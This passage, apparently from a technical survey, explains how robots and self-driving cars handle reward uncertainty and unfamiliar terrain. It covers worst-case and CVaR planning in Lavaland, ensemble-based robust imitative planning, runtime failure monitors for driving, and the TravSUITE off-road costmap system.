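| Left | turning left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | turning left | −3 | +0.5 | −3 |

Turning right has the better worst case when rewards are measured from zero, but turning left does when they are measured from the value of turning left. The candidate rewards are the same in both cases, since left still scores 3 higher than right under Reward 1, and right still scores 0.5 higher than left under Reward 2.

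Demonstrations show which routes an expert prefers, but they can't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to the value of every route changes no preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such shifts don't affect their posterior, but the shifts do affect the worst-case planner that uses it. Someone therefore has to choose a reference point, which amounts to picking a default behaviour. The reference option scores zero under every candidate reward function, so another option can beat it only by being better under all of them.

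Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points for reward. If the starting position is always assigned zero reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average feature counts from training are assigned zero reward, the robot tries to reproduce what it did in training. The third option subtracts log Z(w) from each route's reward, which compares the route with everything else available on the map. Using the training counts worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

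Whether a robot crosses dangerous ground can depend on what its results are compared with. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) gave a simulated robot one demonstration that stayed on white cells and avoided red ones. The robot then had to reach the exit from a corner that the demonstration did not cover, with a short cut through red. A planner using the average reward took the short cut. A planner that maximised its average result over the worst 5 per cent of 2,000 sampled rewards also crossed red, but at a different place. Some of those rewards penalised white cells too, so a long detour over white also scored badly under them. When they measured each result against the demonstrator's, the robot avoided red completely. The demonstrator had walked only on white, so a high penalty for white lowers both results and cancels out, while a high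 penalty for red lowers only the robot's.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the worst-case rule used earlier for water, which measures each option by its shortfall from the best policy under the same reward. In the table, turning left loses at most 0.5 and turning right could lose 3, so the robot turns left, wherever zero is set on the reward scale. If the chosen policy's largest possible shortfall is too large to accept, no way of planning can guarantee a good result, and the robot needs more information from people.

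In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) fix the reference point in advance. They start with a trusted reference policy and a proxy reward, then consider every reward that has a chosen correlation with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits. They rescale each of these candidates so that the reference policy's score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and prove that using other constants would not change which policy is best.

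For a robot facing lava, the states that the reference policy never visits matter most. The correlation doesn't constrain rewards in these states, so a candidate reward can be arbitrarily low there. In theory, the robot should therefore never enter them. In practice, a neural network has to recognise the unvisited states, and when Liu and colleagues trained this network too briefly, policies strayed into them. Their guarantee applies only to policies that stay where the reference policy goes, and they leave better handling of rare and unseen states to future work.

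They also tried a version that restricts the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features, which rules out absurdly harsh ones. Its derivation requires every feature to occur somewhere in the reference policy's behaviour, so it does not cover a lava indicator that is always zero. When they evaluated policies on features missing from training, the restricted version lost much of its advantage, while the unrestricted one hardly changed. Their experiments involved tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy, not navigation.

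### Lavaland with detectors

In Lavaland, the robot moves one cell at a time in four directions. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps are 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass, and neighbouring cells tend to have the same terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, both when it used their method and when it maximised the proxy.

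The easiest condition resembles the mud experiment because the robot can detect lava but has no evidence about its weight in the reward. The literal robot drove through lava when its proxy reward happened to favour that route. The robot that planned for the worst case over its posterior reliably went around the lava, because some sampled rewards gave lava a very low weight.

A harder condition tests what happens when features that always agreed in training disagree. The robot has two sensors, each of which reports dirt, grass or target. They agree everywhere on the training map, but on the test map sensor 1 reports lava as grass and sensor 2 reports it as the target.

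Suppose that training establishes a value of +1 for the target and −0.2 for grass. Each value is the sum of two weights, one per sensor, and the training map provides no evidence about how to divide it. A lava cell receives sensor 1's weight for grass plus sensor 2's weight for the target:

| How the weights divide | Lava cell | Real target |
|---|---|---|
| All on sensor 1 | −0.2 | +1 |
| Half on each | +0.4 | +1 |
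| All on sensor 2 | +1 | +1 |

IRL that starts with equal weights and returns a single estimate splits the weight evenly, as with the paved and flat roads earlier, and values the lava at +0.4. A robot whose proxy relies on sensor 2 cannot tell the lava from its goal and will head for whichever is closer. The posterior keeps every possible split. The real target is worth +1 under all of them, whereas the lava's worst value is −0.2 or less, so worst-case planning leads the robot to the cell on which both sensors agree. In the experiment, the robot planning for the worst case entered the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot did.

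This protection depends on having both sensors in the feature list. Sensor 1 was redundant in training, but if an engineer had removed it for that reason, the robot would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

### Lava without a detector

The hardest conditions remove the lava detector. Each cell provides 50 raw measurements, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that differs by terrain. No single measurement stands for lava. The engineer wants the target to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In one condition, she uses linear regression on 1,000 example cells of those terrains to fit a weighted sum of the measurements to these values.

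The robot can be uncertain about lava even without a name for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one of the 50 numbers is the ground's temperature in degrees above the surrounding air. On grass, dirt and the target it stays near zero, so temperature weights of −0.01 and +0.01 produce the same training behaviour, and the posterior contains both. A lava cell at 900 degrees is worth −9 under the first weight and +9 under the second. The worst-case planner uses −9 and goes around the lava. The spread of possible values widens as a reading moves further outside its training range.

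With raw measurements, the robot avoided lava almost as well as it had with a detector, but this works only if lava differs from familiar ground in a measurement that hardly varied in training. If cooled lava had a crust that gave the same readings as dirt, the robot would assign it dirt's value, with no extra uncertainty. The true reward must also be close to some weighted sum of the measurements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this would probably fail if the only measurements were the red, green and blue values of each cell.

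In the other condition, the engineer first trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigns her reward weights to the labels. Every method did much worse. If the classifier labels even one lava cell "target", the literal robot has a reason to drive there. If errors were independent and each lava cell had just a one-in-ten chance of that label, a map with five lava cells would contain at least one false target 41 per cent of the time.

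The classifier also made the inference harder. The software still had to infer weights on the 50 raw measurements, but the behaviour it had to fit came from labels, which change abruptly where a weighted sum changes gradually. It therefore had to find weights that fitted the behaviour reasonably well and also work out which other weights would fit. When the engineer's proxy was itself a weighted sum of the raw measurements, the proxy's own weights already fitted well, so the software only had to work out which others would.

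By 2026, robots could also use vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, to assess terrain missing from the robots' own training. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model a description of traversable terrain, and the model scores every pixel of a camera image. The software projects the scores onto the ground and treats them as speeds, and a planner finds the fastest route. The system needs no labelled terrain and no training for the task. Ku and colleagues tested it on a physical rover indoors and off-road, and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 generated terrains. *RECAST* (2026) turns a vision-language model's judgments about terrain and collision risk into a costmap. Its success rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's in simulation and 31.4 points higher on a real four-legged robot.

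A model trained on text and pictures of lava has a far better starting point than the Lavaland robot's neutral prior, but its estimates depend on appearance. Ku and colleagues assume that ground that looks like loose sand has similar physical properties. This is usually true, but it helps least where a hazard looks like safe ground. Once the software converts a pixel's score into a speed, the planner again has one number for each place, as it did with mud.

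### The price of avoiding everything new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the main objection to their own method. A robot that avoids lava because it might be terrible will also avoid a giant pot of gold, since some candidate rewards make gold terrible too. The worst-case rule doesn't account for how good the unknown thing might be or how likely the bad outcome is.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an expert demonstrated on a 10-by-10 grid with four terrains, and the robot then crossed a 50-by-50 grid with those four and a fifth. It avoided the fifth completely and favoured the same familiar terrains as the expert. When its moves could go astray at random, it kept further away from the unknown terrain. The robot would have done the same whether or not the fifth terrain was harmful, so its caution kept it safe but could also make it avoid harmless ground.

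Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how a demonstration can remove needless caution. A cart balancing a pole could move left towards a blue block or right towards a yellow one, but it had no information about what would happen if it passed either. An expert who had met only the blue block kept away from it. After learning from that expert alone, the cart stayed in a narrow strip between the blocks. When the researchers added an expert who had met only the yellow block and passed it freely, the cart's range extended to the right. Another remedy is to ask the engineer directly, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommended and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued.

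### Averaging the compatible rewards

If nobody is available to demonstrate or answer questions, the robot still needs a rule for choosing a policy. Of the best-case, worst-case and average-case rules introduced earlier, Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average-case rule in their work on reward centroids. They find the worst-case rule too cautious, and they object that it makes sense only if the candidate rewards are bounded, because otherwise every policy has an infinitely bad worst case. The usual bound keeps each reward between −1 and +1, and it is unclear what bias this introduces. Finding the policy with the best worst case is also computationally hard in general.

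A small example shows how the usual even prior produces the bias mentioned earlier. A robot can stay in a room where there is one thing to do, or leave for good to a room where it can do either A or B. Each of the three activities has a random reward between −1 and +1, and the robot looks far ahead, so the activity it ends up with matters much more than the move. The better of A and B beats the activity in the first room two times out of three, so before anyone has seen a demonstration, the even prior gives a probability of two thirds that the expert will leave.

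A complete policy includes the choice in the second room even if the robot never goes there, so there are four policies: stay or leave, combined with A or B. The even prior gives each staying policy a probability of one sixth and each leaving policy one third. Lazzati and Metelli want all four to be equally likely. That standard is debatable, because an observer would see only three different behaviours in this example (staying, doing A and doing B), and the even prior already gives each of them a third.

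Their alternative limits state values and action advantages instead of rewards. A state's value is the total future reward available from it, and an action's advantage is how far it falls short of the best action in that state. With suitable limits, every policy in the training environment is optimal for an equally large set of rewards.

The robot then plans with the *centroid*, the average of all the compatible rewards within those limits. Lazzati and Metelli derive it exactly, so it needs no sampling and no planning. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid, after rescaling, is

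- 1 for the expert's action in a state the expert visited
- 0 for any other action in such a state

If the expert acts partly at random, as in the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. In both cases, the average reward encourages the robot to repeat the expert's actions. Planning with this reward in the training environment also gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward, if the assumed model of the expert is right.

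Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method on 10-by-10 grids with no hazards. In the new environment, they reversed the controls, so that the action "left" moved the robot right, and sometimes closed off cells. The resulting policies resembled ones designed to match the expert's visits to states and actions as closely as possible, but weighted every visited state equally instead of favouring those visited most often.

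Lava would be a difficult test for this method. When the expert is optimal, the algorithm gives the expert's action in a visited state a reward of 1 and every other action there 0. In an unvisited state, every action gets the average of these rewards, 1/A, where A is the number of available actions. The method treats each cell separately and has no terrain features, so with five actions, each step in an unvisited cell gets 0.2 whether the cell contains lava or dirt. The robot gets the most reward by repeating the expert's actions, but where it has to depart from them, it gets more for a step in unvisited lava than for a step on familiar ground.

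#### When one outcome is catastrophic

A robot that plans by average reward can account for a catastrophe if its prior includes one. Suppose that crossing a patch of unfamiliar ground has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, which the engineer values at −1,000, and is otherwise harmless. The expected reward for crossing is −10. If the reward for the detour is −12, the averaging robot crosses, and the worst-case robot takes the detour.

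Averaging does not distinguish a steady rate of accidents from a small chance of losing the whole fleet. It would be reasonable for many independent risks: if a hundred robots each ran a separate 1 per cent risk, about one would be lost and the fleet would save time overall. But here the risks all depend on whether this kind of ground destroys robots. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it does, the expected loss is still one robot, but the actual loss will be either none or all hundred that cross.

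Averaging is even less safe if the prior excludes catastrophic rewards. If lava's weight is spread evenly between −1 and +1, its average is 0, which is better than grass at −0.2. Even worst-case planning is unsafe with that bound, because the lowest possible reward for crossing three cells of lava is −3. A robot whose only alternative is a detour over 20 cells of grass, with a reward of −4, would drive through the lava. The lowest weight the engineer allows therefore determines the longest detour the robot will take to avoid lava, and demonstrations without lava provide no evidence about what that weight should be.

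The choice between averaging and caution also depends on the task. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that detects an unknown object in its lane with a vacuuming robot that finds an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes because a mistake could kill someone, but the robot can reasonably keep cleaning.

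## Learned driving in road layouts absent from training

The Lavaland robot stayed safe by planning with many candidate rewards. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) apply similar caution to driving, without inferring a reward, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Their method, *robust imitative planning*, trains several neural networks to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive a given path, then looks for a path that scores well under all or most of them. They trained it in one simulated town and tested it on roundabouts, hills and odd-angled turns, none of which were in that town.

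### Scoring a path by how likely an expert is to drive it

Let x be the car's sensor readings and y a path, meaning a list of the car's positions s₁, s₂ and so on over the next few seconds. Each network k gives the path a probability density, built up one position at a time:

q_k(y | x) = p_k(s₁ | x) × p_k(s₂ | s₁, x) × …

Each factor is a bell curve for the next position, given the positions before it. Training raises the density of the paths the expert drove, so this is behaviour cloning with a distribution over whole paths instead of a single action. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018) had already used one such model for planning. Filos and colleagues use an *ensemble* of K models, which differ only in their random starting weights and the random sample of demonstrations each was trained on. The models learn to make similar predictions in familiar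 scenes, but they may extrapolate differently at a roundabout because the demonstrations don't include any.

The planner wants a path that an expert might drive and that ends near the goal, G:

choose y to maximise: combine over k [log q_k(y | x)] + log p(G | y)

The last term decreases as the path ends further from the goal. "Combine" can mean taking the average of the K scores or the lowest score, which is the worst case.

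Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout and must choose between two paths that both end at a goal straight ahead. The last term is the same for each path, so the choice depends only on the models' scores.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Around the island | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

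The worst-case rule sends the car around the island, while the average rule sends it over, because two of the models score the island like an ordinary crossroads. The average rule can still reject a dangerous route, since it averages logarithms and one very low score can outweigh the rest. If model 3 had scored the island below −13, the average rule would also have sent the car around.

Rewards have no natural zero, which was a problem for worst-case planning over them. Densities have a fixed scale, since each model's density must add up to one over all paths. But an uncertain model spreads its density thinly and gives every path a low score, so the worst-case rule may follow the most uncertain model. A path also gets a low score because experts rarely drive it, whether it leads into a wall or to a harmless stop on an empty road, so the scores don't measure harm.

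### Results on recorded driving and unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues first tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving in Boston and Singapore. On 2,073 Boston scenes, the predicted path was on average 3.64 metres from the recorded one with a single model, 3.39 with the average rule and 3.29 with the worst-case rule. The best earlier method they list was off by 3.87 metres on average. They could not choose which scenes went into training and which into testing, so these results are evidence of better prediction in general, but not necessarily in unfamiliar places.

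They built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, to test driving in unfamiliar places. The cars learned from demonstrations by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a map called Town01. The trained cars then attempted four to eleven routes of each unfamiliar type, with ten runs per route. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without an infraction, such as a collision. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent, then infractions per kilometre.

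| Method | Odd-angled turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 / 7.04 | 5.5 / 11.49 | 60.0 / 4.74 | 20.0 / 4.60 |
| Learning by cheating | 0.0 / 5.81 | 20.0 / 3.96 | 50.0 / 1.61 | 8.0 / 3.70 |
| Its teacher, given the simulator's true state | 2.9 / 3.68 | 65.5 / 2.59 | 5.0 / 3.36 | 0.0 / 6.47 |
| Single imitative model | 74.3 / 5.56 | 47.1 / 8.47 | 70.0 / 6.87 | 20.0 / 6.19 |
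| Ensemble, best case | 68.6 / 7.93 | 50.9 / 3.74 | 75.0 / 5.49 | 6.0 / 6.78 |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3 / 7.86 | 64.5 / 5.86 | 97.5 / 0.26 | 38.0 / 5.48 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1 / 4.91 | 62.7 / 3.17 | 87.5 / 1.83 | 42.0 / 4.32 |

Conditional imitation learning is behaviour cloning with an extra input for commands such as "turn left". Learning by cheating trains a camera-based network to copy a teacher network that receives the simulator's true state. (The paper prints the infractions in thousandths per kilometre, but its text quotes the 0.26 as infractions per kilometre. Only that reading is possible, because a single infraction in all the worst-case runs on odd-angled turns, about 7 kilometres of driving, would already come to 0.14.)

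Both cautious rules succeeded more often than the single model in every type of scene. The choice between the two rules matters less. Their success rates on odd-angled turns differ by 3 points, and each rate has a standard error of 14 points. The average rule did better on hills, while the worst-case rule had fewer infractions everywhere else.

The teacher failed every roundabout run even though it had the exact position of everything around it. Better perception would not have been enough, because the training drives contained no example of what to do at a roundabout. The ensemble has the same gap. It can pick the least implausible of the paths its models suggest, but choosing cautiously doesn't help enough if none of the models has learned to drive around an island. The worst-case car still failed 58 per cent of its roundabout runs.

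*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a later planner that did much better at roundabouts without an ensemble. It fits a smooth curve through the waypoints of the car's route and predicts positions relative to that curve, so the plan can follow the route around an island even if the demonstrations contain no roundabouts. The planner succeeded in 80 per cent of roundabout runs, 76 per cent in the busy town and 83 per cent on odd-angled turns. Its infraction rate at roundabouts, 4.44 per kilometre, was no better than the ensemble's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the road geometry, because this planner also used a camera where the ensemble used a laser scanner. Still, the 38-point gain in roundabout success suggests that the right built-in assumption about roads can help more than a measure of uncertainty.

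### Disagreement as an alarm

The ensemble also gives the car a way to recognise that it may be in trouble. Filos and colleagues measure *disagreement* as the variance of the models' scores for a path:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

In the example, u is 18 for the path over the island and 0 for the path around it. The car checks only the path it has chosen, so whether it raises an alarm depends on its planning rule. With a threshold of 10, the car using the average rule would raise an alarm and the car using the worst-case rule would not, although both are at their first roundabout.

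To test the alarm, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They conclude that the ensemble's variance was a useful warning and that the single model's likelihood was not. They show this only in a graph, without detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often the alarm would alert a driver unnecessarily.

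In their adaptive version, AdaRIP, the car requests a path from an expert when the variance exceeds the threshold. It then follows the path, stores it as a new demonstration and updates the models. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert has to help only when the models disagree. On the scenes where the ordinary version did worst, success rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations, but the paper again shows the gains only as curves. The expert in these tests was the simulator's autopilot, which can answer at once, whereas a person would have to notice the request, understand the scene and take the wheel. Filos and colleagues add that the models can forget what they learned earlier and that the updates need a lot of data.

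### When all the models are wrong together

The main objection to ensembles is that models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If model 3 had also given the island a score of −1, the car would have driven over it under both rules, and the variance would have been zero, giving no sign of the error.

Adding models helps only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. If each model independently had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous path and giving it a low score, an ensemble of five would miss the danger 17 per cent of the time, and an ensemble of ten only 3 per cent. But if every model has learned the same misleading association from the recordings, ten models are no more likely than one to detect the danger.

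In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tested an ensemble and a single model on 100 tasks in Town01, where the demonstrations came from, and 100 in the less familiar Town02. The ensemble failed in 77 per cent of tasks in Town01 and 83 per cent in Town02, compared with 65 and 74 per cent for the single model. Many of the failures were *inertia*, in which the car stops and never starts again. Samsami and colleagues attribute this to misleading associations in the demonstrations, such as the brake light on the dashboard. Their own method, which chooses the speed from two learned variables related mainly to the car in front, failed in 20 and 38 per cent of tasks. A blind spot shared by the ensemble's members is a likely explanation for its failures, but this is not established because the study did not measure whether the members agreed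 before a failure.

*Shifts* (2021) provides a larger test on real driving, with 600,000 scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Models trained to predict vehicle movements in dry weather in Moscow were then tested on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, including some with rain and snow. Their errors grew, but their uncertainty scores barely distinguished the new conditions from the old. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Ensembles of five models scored 52.1 and 50.9 per cent, slightly below the single models.

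A new city may not be difficult to drive in, so an ensemble could fail this test and still warn of its own mistakes. The results on this are mixed. *Shifts* combines the size of the errors and how well the uncertainty ranks them into one score, where lower is better. For a simple behaviour-cloning model, using five copies cut this score by 18 per cent, from 12.91 to 10.57. The errors themselves shrank by only 4 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from better ranking. For the kind of model that Filos and colleagues used, the score got worse, from 14.32 to 15.16.

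CARNOVEL provides the best evidence for ensembles. On roundabouts, an ensemble succeeded 6 per cent of the time when the planner used its most favourable model and 42 per cent when it used the least favourable. This difference shows that the models did not all make the same mistakes.

Later work suggests that disagreement is informative near the training data but much less informative far from it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studies *world models*, networks that predict what will happen after an action. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the robot behaved much as it had in training, but only 0.027 when it acted at random. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) cites a possible mechanism, in which some world models drift back towards familiar situations over a long prediction. The ensemble members would then agree even as the prediction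 moved further from what would really happen.

Larger networks may not solve this. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that disagreement among ensemble members can shrink as models grow, even far from the training data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained graph networks, which process data arranged as linked points, converge to nearly the same function and keep agreeing under a shift that increases their errors. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that disagreement about speed rose before a collision, but the method missed some other dangerous situations, possibly because the training data had too few examples of them or examples that were too one-sided.

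### Planning a return to familiar states

When a robot does recognise that it has left familiar territory, it can try to go back. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, combine a cloned policy with a planner for this purpose. The policy, with some random variation, proposes 4,000 short sequences of five actions. A world model predicts the states each sequence leads to, and the planner scores those states by their closeness to the demonstrations:

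r(s) = −(distance from s to the nearest demonstrated state)

The robot takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Cideron and colleagues also tried using ensemble disagreement as the score, treating greater disagreement as a sign that the robot was further from its training data.

One test of the method used a simulated robot arm with 200 human demonstrations per task, starting the arm in more varied positions than the demonstrator had. With starting positions spread five times as widely as the original, the planner placed a can in a bin 20 to 30 percentage points more often than an ensemble of cloned policies. The world model had learned only from demonstrations, so its predictions were weakest where the robot needed them to return to familiar states. Practice improved the results, and after 500,000 steps the version using distance did best. With the widest spread, it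 led the cloned ensemble by about 50 points on two of the three tasks. It also learned to try again after a failed grasp, while the cloned policy carried on as if it were holding the object.

Measuring the distance to every demonstrated state is slow with large datasets and difficult with camera images. Cideron and colleagues also did not use a physical robot. Returning to a familiar state makes sense for a car that has drifted towards the kerb on a known kind of road, but at the first roundabout it encounters, there may be no familiar state within reach that is also on the way to the goal.

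*InFeR* (2025) trains a camera-based navigation policy to find the unfamiliar part of its input. A hand-written rule then recovers by moving the robot away from that part and back towards a familiar state. *Rewind-IL* (2026) returns a robot arm to a saved checkpoint when its successive plans become inconsistent, but a car in traffic could seldom go back to an earlier state.

### Failure detection in 2025 and 2026

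On the *Shifts* data, a method from *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) detects unfamiliar scenes clearly better than the ensembles do. It trains a network to predict the second half of a vehicle's recent movement from the first half. Since the second half has already happened, the monitor can check the prediction immediately. It then computes the gradient of the error at the network's last layer, which indicates how much the network would have to change to fit the observed movement. A large gradient marks the scene as unfamiliar. This score reached an AUROC of 71.0 per cent, against 50.9 to 52.8 for the versions of robust imitative planning. The size of the error alone scored 51.0.

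The same monitor warned of collisions in a simple traffic simulator. At intersections, it distinguished collisions from safe runs one second before impact with an AUROC of 96.1 per cent, compared with 67.9 per cent for the best alternative. The simulator's driving policy had learned by trial and error, not from demonstrations. On another dataset, where De Vita and colleagues removed certain manoeuvres from training, unfamiliar examples often had smaller gradients than familiar ones. An alarm triggered by large gradients would therefore have tended to flag the familiar examples instead.

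Other monitors learn from recorded failures. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train a small predictor to detect whether a collision or other serious failure will follow within two seconds. It uses the internal features of a trained driving network, with separate treatment of those for other road users, the car itself and the map. They trained the predictor on 132 simulated routes, chose settings on 44 more and tested it on another 44. Its AUROC was 0.833, 0.868 and 0.853 for three driving networks, compared with 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810 for a monitor that checks whether successive plans are consistent.

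The advantage was smaller when measured by the share of failures caught. With a threshold chosen on the test routes to keep false alarms below 5 per cent of safe moments, the predictor caught 50, 73 and 71 per cent of failures. When Liang and colleagues fixed the threshold beforehand, as would be necessary in a real car, it caught only 44 per cent on the first network, while the consistency check caught 60 per cent. Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean three minutes of false alarms in every hour of safe driving.

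A monitor may not need the network's internal features. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors for one of the same driving networks on nuScenes recordings, counting a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's path. A monitor using internal features reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding internal features to the second monitor brought no measurable gain, even for failures such as touching the road boundary, which cannot be determined from the plan alone. Liang and colleagues' main comparison was with risk formulas rather than monitors trained on the plan, which may explain why internal features looked more valuable in their study.

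Advani and colleagues also compared novelty detection with learning from failures as ways to predict errors in a network that maps lanes from camera images. A novelty score based on the network's internal features predicted inaccurate maps with an AUROC of 0.729 at best. A monitor trained on failures reached 0.780 using internal features and 0.825 using only the network's map. Unfamiliar input therefore helps predict errors, but many unfamiliar scenes cause none and some familiar ones do. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) accounts for this by raising an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. It sets both thresholds from successful runs, so it needs no recorded failures.

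Disagreement within an ensemble is no longer the preferred signal for monitoring learned driving policies, though it remains standard for world models. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) also uses the spread between several stop-sign detectors as a proxy for their unknown uncertainty. An ensemble needs several trained networks, whereas Liang and colleagues' predictor adds under 3 per cent to the running time of a single network. However, their main comparison includes no ensemble, so the *Shifts* data are more direct evidence against disagreement. Unlike monitors such as theirs, though, an ensemble does not need recorded crashes for training.

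Some systems explicitly check the plan. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses rules to accept or reject each proposed path and calls a recovery planner if none passes. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) leaves an existing planner unchanged but adds a safety margin at road edges and rules for stopping behind other vehicles. Across 3,625 simulated scenes, the number with an incident fell from 103 to 45, and on the official test the distance driven per incident rose from 0.83 to 2.28 kilometres. The rules were written for failures already observed in this planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a monitor rejects too many plans and leaves the car stuck in the road. The simulated scenes lasted five seconds, which was too short to reveal this.

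## An off-road vehicle meets traffic cones absent from its training drives

The ensemble of driving models was tested on unfamiliar roundabouts only in a simulator. TravSUITE, which Triest and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in Sydney in July 2026, applies similar caution to a full-size all-terrain vehicle, using a costmap learned from human driving. On a winter test course, a group of traffic cones stood in the trail, and no training drive had included cones. When the planner used the average of each cell's possible costs, it chose a path straight through the cones. When it averaged only the higher costs, it chose a path that left the trail and went around them through the grass.

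### Learning a range of costs for each cell

Triest and colleagues recorded about four hours of expert driving at two sites, across all four seasons. They trained the network on about half of it and kept the rest, including everything from the second site, for testing.

The network learns costs by maximum-entropy IRL. For each cell, it outputs a probability for each of 32 cost levels between 0 and 5. It also outputs a distribution over the maximum safe speed. Speed is easier to learn than cost because the recordings contain the expert's actual speed in every cell the vehicle crossed, while the network must infer costs from the expert's choice of some cells over others.

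Much of the map is missing when the vehicle has to plan, because laser readings thin out with distance and bushes hide whatever is behind them. Later readings often fill these gaps, since the vehicle drove on and saw the same places from closer up. Triest and colleagues therefore combine earlier and later readings into a fuller map, leaving out cells that the vehicle never saw from within 10 metres. They train the network to predict this map from the readings the vehicle had when it had to plan, a task known as *inpainting*. Inpainting needs no human labels and gives the network a target for most of the map, whereas IRL corrects only the cells on the expert's and the planner's routes.

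Inpainting made the planned paths more like the expert's. Triest and colleagues measured the difference with a score based on the distance from points on one path to the nearest points on the other. With the same training drives, inpainting reduced this score from 1.77 to 1.39 on held-out ground at the main site, and from 1.54 to 1.40 at the second site. Without inpainting, the large network did worse at both sites than a much smaller one, apparently because the demonstrations alone were too few to train it well.

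Inpainting also helped on the vehicle. At one point the next waypoint lay about 150 metres to the left, beyond vegetation hidden from the camera. The small network, which had no inpainting, gave this area a low cost, and the vehicle drove in and got stuck. The networks with inpainting gave it a high cost, so the planner chose a longer route along the trail.

Inpainting is less useful for cones because the network learns to complete maps from drives that had no cones. In one version of the system, a hand-designed formula calculated costs from the completed map. The map reproduced the cones poorly, and the formula set their cost too low.

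### Averaging the worst cases

A route planner needs a single cost for each cell, so the software has to reduce the distribution to one number. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does this by averaging only the worst cases:

CVaR_ν(C) = the average of the cost C over the worst 1 − ν of the probability

The number ν sets the level of caution. At ν = 0 the average is the mean over all cases. At ν = 0.8, the most cautious setting in TravSUITE, it covers only the worst fifth of them.

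Suppose that a cell of grass certainly costs 3, while a cell containing a cone costs 1 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2:

| Cell | Mean (ν = 0) | Worst half (ν = 0.5) | Worst fifth (ν = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cone | 2.8 | 4.6 | 10 |

If both routes cross the same number of cells, a planner using the mean drives through the cones, while one using the worst fifth goes around them on the grass. Even mild caution is enough here, because the planner chooses the grass once ν exceeds 0.1.

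Unlike the worst-case rule in Lavaland, CVaR accounts for how likely the bad outcome is. If the probability of a cost of 10 were only 0.02, the average of the worst fifth would be 1.9 and the vehicle would drive through, whereas the worst-case rule would still use 10.

TravSUITE caps costs at 5, which limits how long a detour the vehicle will take, as the lowest allowed reward did for the Lavaland robot. It also calculates CVaR separately for each cell before the planner adds up the costs. Like the step-by-step worst case, this can make a long stretch of slightly doubtful ground look worse than it probably is.

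### Sixteen networks in 2023

*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier vehicle test that obtained the range of costs from an ensemble of 16 networks trained on about an hour of driving. Each network predicted one cost per cell, and the software took the CVaR of the 16 predictions. With ν = 0.9, the worst tenth of the 16 predictions is only 1.6 predictions, so the result depended almost entirely on the one or two highest.

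(As printed, the paper's equation for CVaR leaves out the division by 1 − ν. Taken literally, it would give the cone cell a cost of 2 at ν = 0.8 instead of 10, but the accompanying text correctly describes an average.)

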